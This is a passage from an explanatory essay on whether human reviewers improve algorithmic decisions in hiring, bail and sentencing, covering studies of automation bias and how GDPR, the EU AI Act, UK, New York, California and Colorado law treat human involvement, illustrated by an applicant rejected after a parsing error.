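With e at 10%, the right-hand side is 9, so he has to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a correct one. In the example he is only six times as likely. He would break even if he corrected 45% of the errors, or if he reversed only about 3.3% of the correct recommendations. The condition also means that more than half of his reversals have to be right, and only 30 of his 75 (40%) were.

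The condition gets harder to meet as the software improves. The required ratio is about 2.3 if the software is wrong 30% of the time, but 49 if it is wrong 2% of the time. Reviewers may also be less attentive when the software is good. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones with a high-quality AI system but benefited more from a weaker one.

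How often the recruiter disagrees with the software is a poor measure of whether he improves its decisions. If 60 of his 75 reversals were right, the company would end up with 55 mistakes (40 by the software that he left in place and 15 of his own) instead of 115, even though he would disagree just as often.

The formula also weights all mistakes equally. Suppose the recruiter reverses only rejections. His 30 corrections give qualified people an interview, while his 45 new mistakes only waste the company's time on interviews with unqualified people. The company might reasonably prefer this to letting the software decide alone. It might also prefer it to having a recruiter decide without software, since he could make far more than 115 mistakes.

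### Deference to biased recommendations

Green distinguishes two forms of automation bias. People may fail to act because the software gave no alert, or they may follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In hiring, people who defer to an algorithm can adopt the racial bias they are supposed to catch.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the US. Participants read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, two belonged to one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers made the first four about equally good, using ratings of the work histories from a separate group of people. Each participant first chose without advice and then saw simulated AI recommendations, some neutral and some racially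 biased.

For well-paid jobs, participants without advice chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. With milder bias, based on what the researchers had measured in real language models, participants' choices closely matched the AI's preferences. They resisted the AI slightly, and only when its bias was most extreme.

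Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose three of the remaining four, so the 90% figure means that a white candidate got an interview about 95% of the time and an equally qualified non-white candidate about 55% of the time. The impact ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.58, well below the four-fifths threshold.

The experiment cannot be used to estimate what share of errors people correct, because every recommended candidate could do the job and so no single recommendation was clearly wrong. The bias was in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw only two biased sets. A recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time could likewise have a good reason for accepting each recommendation and still pass on discrimination. To detect it, someone has to compare selection rates over many decisions, and giving a person the final say over each case does not require anyone to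 make that comparison.

Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor made different choices when they saw them, at least in some conditions. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people connect racial groups with high or low status. This seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant. The participants were online workers, most with little or no experience of hiring. Professional recruiters might have noticed more, although hiring experience made no detectable difference in an exploratory analysis.

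### Following advice that confirms a belief

People may also follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. In two experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance from either source if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

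*‘Just like I thought’* describes a related tendency among Dutch police officers. In an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, they trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. This tendency helps when the officer's intuition is sound and the software is wrong. But an officer who shares the software's prejudice will approve the resulting error, and a prejudiced officer may ignore fair software that contradicts him.

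The hiring experiment fits this pattern less well. Participants followed recommendations that went against racial stereotypes about as often as those that matched them. Perhaps they had no strong opinion about four similar CVs, while police officers can compare a recommendation with years of experience.

When selective adherence does occur, an average value of c can hide who benefits from the reviewer. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 100 applicants, and half of these rejections fit the recruiter's prejudices. If he corrects 10% of that half and 50% of the other, he corrects 30 in all, the same share as in the first example, but only five of those corrections go to people he is prejudiced against.

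### Judges who keep their independence

Judges seem to defer less. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court, and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. In one laboratory study, algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence on judges weakened over time, the opposite of what one would expect if they were becoming dependent on it.

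The strongest evidence comes from the only randomised field trial so far, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used US risk tool, in only some of these cases. They followed it 70% of the time. Their error rates for reoffending did not differ significantly between cases with and without it.

Judges would have reached many of the same decisions on their own, so the 70% agreement rate does not measure how often they deferred to the tool. They were willing to disagree with it in the other 30% of decisions, and may often have been right to. One analysis that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss found that the tool's recommendations, taken alone, were wrong more often than the judges' unaided decisions and were needlessly harsh about cash bail.

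Such tools are only moderately accurate. Researchers often measure their accuracy as the chance that a random person who goes on to offend or miss court gets a higher risk score than a random person who does not. Guessing would give 0.5, and a review of six US pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73. A judge therefore has good reason to treat the risk score as one piece of evidence among several. The result might be different with a much better tool, since judges would have less reason to disagree with it and more to lose by doing so.

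However, people who act independently of an algorithm's advice do not necessarily improve on it. When Virginia judges departed from the tool's advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Green cites evidence that judges in several other US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which increased detention.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, a minority of whom outperformed the algorithm's predictions. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges picked out the parts that mattered. A right to override helps if its holder knows something relevant that the software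 does not.

The review is limited evidence of independence because it is not a systematic survey, most of its studies come from the US, and only a few tools have been rigorously evaluated. Kentucky's bail reform also counts somewhat against the review's general conclusion. There, a recommendation written into the law substantially increased lenient decisions, perhaps because it shielded judges from blame.

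### Recruiters who look beyond the list

At Jobindex, the Danish job portal, recruiters seem to have reduced an algorithm's gender bias. For each vacancy, the software recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can look at this list or skip it, and either way they can search the database themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. It compares women's chance of being selected with men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances:

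| How candidates were selected | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Recruiter who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiter who looked at the list and also searched | 0.854 |

The combination of software and recruiters did best, mostly because of the searches that recruiters ran themselves after reviewing the software's list. The ratio was 0.876 among candidates they found in those searches and 0.791 among candidates they contacted from the list. The latter was lower than the ratio for recruiters who never looked at the list.

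Recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for, partly by industry and difficulty, so differences between the vacancies may explain why recruiters with the list did better than recruiters alone. The ratio also compares women and men in the whole database and does not show whether recruiters contacted the best candidates.

Still, these recruiters had advantages that participants in the American hiring experiment lacked. They were professionals, the site hid candidates' names, photos and gender, and they could look for people the software had missed, which makes the software's bias easier to escape. The American participants had to choose from five CVs that showed each candidate's name and student associations.

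### Control makes people more willing to use an algorithm

Another reason for organisations to keep a human involved is that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American pupils had done in a maths test. They could choose help from either a statistical model or another person. Participants knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentile points on average.

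Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to submit its prediction unchanged. When they could adjust the prediction, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in the predictions they submitted.

Participants' adjustments made predictions less accurate, although the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant for advice from the model alone. Participants were less likely to adjust the predictions with the largest errors, and changed them by less when they did. They also stayed closer to the model's predictions than to the human ones, even though the two never differed by more than two percentile points.

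One likely reason is that participants saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model had used. If those facts made a weak pupil look strong, both the model and the participant overestimated the pupil. A recruiter who sees only what the parser extracted from a CV has the same problem.

Sele and Chugunova add in a blog post on the experiment that the balance between uptake and accuracy depends on the software's reliability, the reviewer's expertise, and whether the reviewer can see and understand the software's inputs. Participants were not experts and never learned whether their adjustments had helped. Trained staff who received feedback might do better, but many recruiters and judges receive little feedback.

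### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The best-known argument that a human reviewer is a poor safeguard comes from Green's survey of 41 policy documents. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches depend on people overseeing software effectively, and that people are mostly unable to do so.

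An agency can escape a restriction on fully automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. A reviewer with discretion to overrule the algorithm has more control, but people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In London, police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a plainly mistaken match. American judges, by contrast, readily disagree with the algorithms that advise them, but often in harmful ways.

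The documents that require meaningful oversight do not define it. They suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that judges can already disagree with the software, and that this has not improved their decisions. The other two conditions are very hard to meet.

His second objection is that these policies make matters worse by giving people a false sense of security. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the human who has the last word, a practice called human-washing. If the decision goes wrong, the employee may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame despite having had little control.

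The evidence supports Green's claim that giving a human the final say is not a reliable safeguard, but not the stronger claim that reviewers are generally useless. Green himself mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The Jobindex recruiters made the algorithm's recommendations more balanced, and judges in the field trial did no detectable harm. Average accuracy may also be the wrong standard if the reviewer's job is to catch rare but disastrous mistakes, though participants in the Swiss experiment did not catch the worst errors.

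Green wants to replace trust in the individual reviewer with what he calls institutional oversight, not to let algorithms decide alone. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and present evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates people's rights, the agency should not use it, even with a reviewer.

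### Better conditions for reviewers

A more optimistic view is that reviewers fail because organisations give them too little time, information or reason to think for themselves. The timing of the advice may matter, for example. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after reaching their own judgment. Incorrect support affected their judgments. A recruiter who writes down his own assessment first can at least compare the score with it, and a record of both would let his manager see how often the score changed his mind. But someone who has committed to an opinion may dismiss good advice, as the police officers' preference for confirmation suggests.

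Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker. They had no effect on the police officers' trust in the recommendations. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart that warned people about an AI system's ethnic bias. The 48 American participants, none of them experts, decided whether to grant parole in cases adapted from real criminal records. They decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus the chart. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right exactly half the time.

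Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% of the time with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .305). Together with the accuracy figures, these averages make it possible to work out c and w:

| Condition | Wrong recommendations corrected (c) | Right recommendations reversed (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 51% | 32% |
| Recommendation and chart | 53% | 34% |

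If the chart had any effect, it made participants slightly more willing to disagree with all recommendations, and it hardly helped them tell good ones from bad. They still improved on the AI, which was easy because it was wrong half the time. If they reversed recommendations at the same rates when reviewing software with a 10% error rate, they would raise the error rate to about 34%.

Daish and colleagues also report that decisions became fairer. The shares of Black and white candidates to whom a participant denied parole differed, in either direction, by an average of 27 percentage points without AI, 19 with a recommendation and 14 with the chart. But participants made eight decisions without AI, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart, and chance alone produces wider gaps when there are fewer decisions. Tossing a coin for each decision would produce average gaps of about 27, 20 and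 14 points. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort their results. But the coin-toss gaps are so close to the reported ones that the unequal numbers may explain the entire apparent improvement.

It may be more promising to make careless reversals harder. In the first example, suppose the recruiter could overrule the software only by naming a relevant fact that it had missed or misread. If this reduced his wrong reversals from 5% to 2% and he still corrected 30% of the errors, the final error rate would be

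0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.088,

or 8.8%, which is better than the software alone. The danger is that a tired recruiter would stop correcting errors as well, because accepting the recommendation would take less work.

### Testing reviewers before relying on them

An organisation could meet Green's demand for evidence by testing whether its reviewers help before it introduces the software. It could give them old cases with known results, or insert files with deliberate errors, such as a CV from which the parser has dropped two years. It could then count how many errors they correct and how many good recommendations they make worse.

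The test would have to be fairly large. With 1,000 cases and a 10% error rate, the estimate of c would be based on 100 errors, so a result of 30% would have a margin of about nine points either way. Inserting more errors would narrow the margin, but it would also make the software look worse than it is and might make reviewers more cautious. They may work more carefully during a test anyway, so the organisation would need to repeat the test without notice once reviewing has become routine.

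Many decisions also have no known right answer. If a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have offended after release. Inserted errors avoid this problem for mistakes of fact, such as a misread date, but they cannot be used to test whether a sentence is just. Green's requirement of public approval would help there, since the public can debate the decision's goals. But an agency determined to buy a system could still write a justification that overstates the evidence.

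### Dividing the work between judge and machine

Courts could also avoid joint decisions by dividing the work. Software would transcribe hearings, sort documents and remove names from published judgments, while the judge would establish the facts and decide the case without a recommendation. The judge would then have no machine verdict to approve without scrutiny, and it would be clear who had done what. Where the work cannot be divided, as when software drafts a judgment and the judge edits it, the court would have to give the whole task to one or the other.

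This arrangement protects the judge's control better than a right to override does, but clerical help is hard to separate from help that shapes the decision. A summary of the evidence looks clerical, yet it can influence the judge, as AI summaries of interviews can influence recruiters. Even a recruiter who never saw a score might reject Dana because of the parser's mistake, and he would believe the decision was entirely his own.

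## Where the law separates deciding from advising

Many legal protections apply only when an algorithm makes the decision. An organisation can therefore reduce its duties by having an employee confirm what the software recommends. Lawmakers have responded with tests of what that employee actually does, and these tests vary from place to place.

Suppose the company that rejected Dana no longer lets its software send rejection letters without a recruiter's approval. The recruiter sees each applicant's name and score, takes about ten seconds, and has approved every rejection since he started the job. Dana's score is 38 because the parser dropped two years of her experience. The recruiter could open her file and put her on the shortlist, so formally the software only advises him.

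### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces its Article 22, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Applying it to Dana takes four steps:

1. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate someone).
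2. It must have a legal effect or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so a rejected job application qualifies.
3. The company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.
4. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

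The contract exception could cover some hiring. European data protection regulators gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and may be unable to draw up a shortlist without automatic sifting. Necessity is harder to argue for the average pymetrics position, which drew 2,404 applications. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that automation could count as necessary even where a human could have made the decision.

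Dana may have more rights if software decides alone than if a recruiter copies its decision. If the recruiter's approval counts as human involvement, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and she cannot use it to demand a proper review. She would still have the GDPR's general rights to see her data and correct errors.

*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a public summary from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated if it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, that would let the company avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter click to approve each decision. Under the European regulators' stricter joint guidance, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The approving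 recruiter has the authority but looks at almost none of the data, so Dana's rejection probably counts as automated.

### When a score counts as the decision

One organisation can also produce the score while another makes the decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

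A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it had made no decision, because any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent choice.

The court rejected this argument (National Law Review). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court relied on the German judges' description of lending practice, in which a low score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

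The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the court had treated only the lender as making a decision, OQ could have questioned the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain an automated decision. The judgment places that duty on the organisation that has the information. SCHUFA also needed a valid exception for its scoring, and the court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided one.

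The approving recruiter follows the score even more closely than those lenders did, since every score below 50 leads to a rejection. A vendor that calculates scores for its own purposes could therefore be making the decision about Dana. If the vendor only processes applications on the employer's instructions, the employer would probably be responsible for both the score and the rejection.

The court did not define "draws strongly". A good test would be to change the scores on some files and see whether the recruiter's decisions change with them. If Dana's file leads to a rejection at 38 and an interview at 70, the score is determining the decision. This test would be better than measuring how often he agrees with the software, since a careful recruiter can agree with good software without relying on it. A regulator could require such a test, though few applicants could arrange one themselves.

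In 2025, the same court strengthened the right to information in a case about a refused mobile phone contract. The person affected can demand an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. If the company says this would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh that concern against the person's right to information. For Dana, a useful explanation would include the years of experience the software had counted.

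### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, relies less on the line between deciding and advising. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, even if the software only advises a recruiter. The Act exempts tools that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that only prepare material for a human, unless they profile people. Software that scores candidates would therefore normally fall within the Act.

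Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. A recruiter who approves a system's recommendations must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that allows recruiters ten seconds per applicant and shows them only a score would struggle to meet that standard.

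Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on companies, and neither entitles Dana to a second review. Article 86, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does give her a right of her own when the deployer (here, the employer) makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. Even if a human made the decision, she could ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, provided that the decision significantly affected her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

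However, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review lists education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the other uses affected.

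The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The text does not settle whether the right can be used before then. An employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until that date. Dana could reply that lawmakers delayed the neighbouring provisions and would have delayed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

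Another rule could exempt hiring software for much longer. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's preamble, selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and supply the same design to Dana's company in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. Read literally, the exemption also covers the right to an explanation. Software for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed.

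The Omnibus also softened a training duty already in force. Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement that overseers be competent remains, but it is among the requirements postponed.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

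The approving recruiter very likely fails this test. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public services, warns against review that is only a "token gesture" and calls for competent reviewers who act in good time. It also distinguishes between human review that determines whether a decision counts as solely automated and human review that the organisation must provide as a safeguard. A ten-second glance would be inadequate for either purpose.

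The consequences of failing the test have changed, however. The EU still prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows them, with stricter conditions if they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The safeguards are in Part 5 of the Act, *Data protection and privacy*. Dana must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

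Before the Bill became law, the Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that, except where sensitive data are involved, the Bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. Under the new rules, Dana may be able to ask for a person to look at her application only after she has been rejected. But a company that can lawfully automate has less reason to hide the automation, because admitting that a computer made the decision no longer makes the rejection unlawful. The admission does trigger the four safeguards, though, which a company may still want to avoid.

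The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* summarises its conditions: a system must make a decision about a person, the decision must be significant, and no human may be meaningfully involved. The ICO proposes a broad meaning of "decision", which matters in hiring because an employer might claim that the only decision is the manager's final choice among the interviewees. On a broad reading, removing Dana from the pool before the interviews is also a decision, and carefully interviewing someone else does not count as human involvement in it.

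The draft is to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) notes that regulations in force from 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare one. The government can also specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to rule out ten-second approvals, or to accept a form of review that achieves very little.

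Many employers seem unaware that their recruitment decisions legally count as automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. It concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations on the Use of Automated Decision-Making* also reports that employers often used such tools without effective oversight. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

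### Two American court cases

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 22. People have instead challenged algorithms under the constitutional right to due process, which protects against unfair procedures by public bodies. In the two best-known cases, a human formally made the decision, but the courts reached different results.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him as high risk. The developer kept secret how the tool weighted the factors. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The judge had given other reasons for it and had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and Loomis had been able to check the answers and records used in the report.

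The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the report to carry written warnings, including one that studies have questioned whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. But a judge can satisfy much of this ruling by declaring that the score was not decisive, and may believe this and be wrong. The hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues found that advice can change people's choices even when they think it is poor.

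The Houston teachers' case concerned scores that were supposed to measure how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The school district used them in deciding whose contracts to end. A private company calculated the scores and kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their own. In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, because a teacher could lose a job over a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code that no one could prove. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

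The Houston judge focused more on whether a teacher could find an error than on who had the final say. That focus would suit Dana, whose problem is a misread date, but neither case would help her because due process binds public bodies and her employer is a private company. Even against a public employer, the teachers needed a legally protected interest in keeping their jobs, which their contracts gave them. An applicant usually has no such interest in getting a job.

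### New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias within the year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, using impact ratios like the 0.70 calculated earlier for women at Dana's company.

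Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. The approving recruiter considers only the score, so his company needs an audit. But the company could tell him to weigh the score, the applicant's education and a cover letter equally. If he kept rejecting everyone who scored below 50, the law should still apply, but the written policy would make the company look exempt, and the city would have to find out what he really does.

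The law also sets no minimum ratio, so the company could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. Employers must tell candidates how to ask for an alternative process, but they don't have to provide one. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had found one violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group.

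California has two sets of rules that distinguish deciding from advising in different ways. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The approving recruiter analyses nothing, so these regulations would cover Dana's rejection. Businesses must comply with this part of the regulations from 1 January 2027. Dana could then expect notice before the company uses the software and an explanation on request. She might also be able to opt out, though businesses don't have to offer this for some hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

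If the recruiter started to read each file properly, Dana would lose these rights. That may be reasonable, since she would get the attention the rights are meant to secure, but she could not check whether the recruiter was really reading the files. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, avoid this problem because they also cover systems that only facilitate a human decision. The company cannot defend discrimination by pointing to the recruiter's approval, and it must keep the relevant records for four years. The regulations do not help with errors unrelated to a protected characteristic, such as a misread date.

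### Colorado's test of material influence

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026 and that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI is pending. The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

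The act covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, housing, credit or similar matters. The output must be more than a negligible factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. ZwillGen notes that, unlike California's privacy regulations, the act does not automatically exclude decisions that a human reviews. A company might still fall outside the act if its reviewer examined every output and the information behind it and then reached an independent judgment, but the approving recruiter could not make that argument.

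After rejecting Dana, the company would have 30 days to send her a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it. She could then ask to correct her data and to have a person reconsider her application. The reviewer must have authority and training, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and "not default to the system output". The recruiter who approved the rejection would qualify only if he changed how he works.

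Dana can have the missing two years restored, but the act does not require the company to correct a score, so the score of 38 could remain unless someone reconsiders the application. The company must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 1,000 rejected applicants per position could argue that the 25 hours needed to review a tenth of them would cost too much.

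Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The draft of 11 August 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), proposes two standards for material influence and a presumption that a company can rebut (Byte Back, 2026). A public hearing on the draft was scheduled for 26 October. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who picks the software's highest-ranked candidates. The draft would presume that the software materially influenced the recruiter's choice, partly because the choice matches its output.

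Such a presumption would also apply to careful recruiters who happen to agree with good software. But it would make the company explain the agreement, and the company is the party that knows how long its recruiters spend on each file and what they open. Without the presumption, someone outside the company would have to prove that the recruiter had merely copied the score.

The act has a gap earlier in the process because it excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. An employer could replace Dana's score with a summary that left out her two years of experience, and the recruiter could reject her on that basis. Recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues already pass AI summaries to managers who rarely check the originals. The exclusion should not protect a summary that contains a recommendation, but an omission can influence a reader without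 recommending anything.

### Rights for the applicant and duties for the company

The regimes also differ in how much Dana can do herself if the company ignores them:

| Rules | Does the recruiter's approval take her rejection outside them? | What Dana can ask for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, a challenge | In force |
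| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | No individual review | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | An explanation | Formally in force, practical effect unclear |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Probably not | Information, representations, human intervention, a challenge | In force |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Not while the score is his only criterion | Notice and details about the data | In force |
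| California privacy regulations | Probably not | Notice, an explanation, sometimes an opt-out | Must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No | An account of the software's role, correction, limited human review | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

Under the GDPR and its UK version, Dana can complain to a regulator or sue the company herself. Colorado's act gives her rights but no new right to sue over them. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* stresses that only the attorney general can enforce the act. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general generally has to give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action. The legislature's budget assumed that the state's legal department would need only 0.4 of an extra full-time post for the work.

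One advantage of a right of challenge is that Dana knows her own history, so she can spot the missing two years more easily than an auditor who compares selection rates. Job seekers also value an appeal more than an audit. But to use it, she has to know that software was involved, and she may not want to quarrel with a company she hopes to work for. Her rights under Article 22 also depend on how the recruiter handled her application, which only the company can see.

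Duties on the organisation apply even if no applicant complains. The AI Act's oversight duty, for example, would require the company to give its recruiter enough training and support. An audit can show that the software recommends far fewer women than men, which no one could tell from a single rejection. However, a company can treat its duties as a formality, by commissioning an audit and ignoring a bad result, and an applicant may have no way to make it do more.

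A complaint can also trigger duties to other people. The GDPR requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data. Once Dana has shown that the parser misreads a common date format, her employer has to look for the same mistake in the files of applicants who never complained, including those whose rejections the recruiter has already approved.
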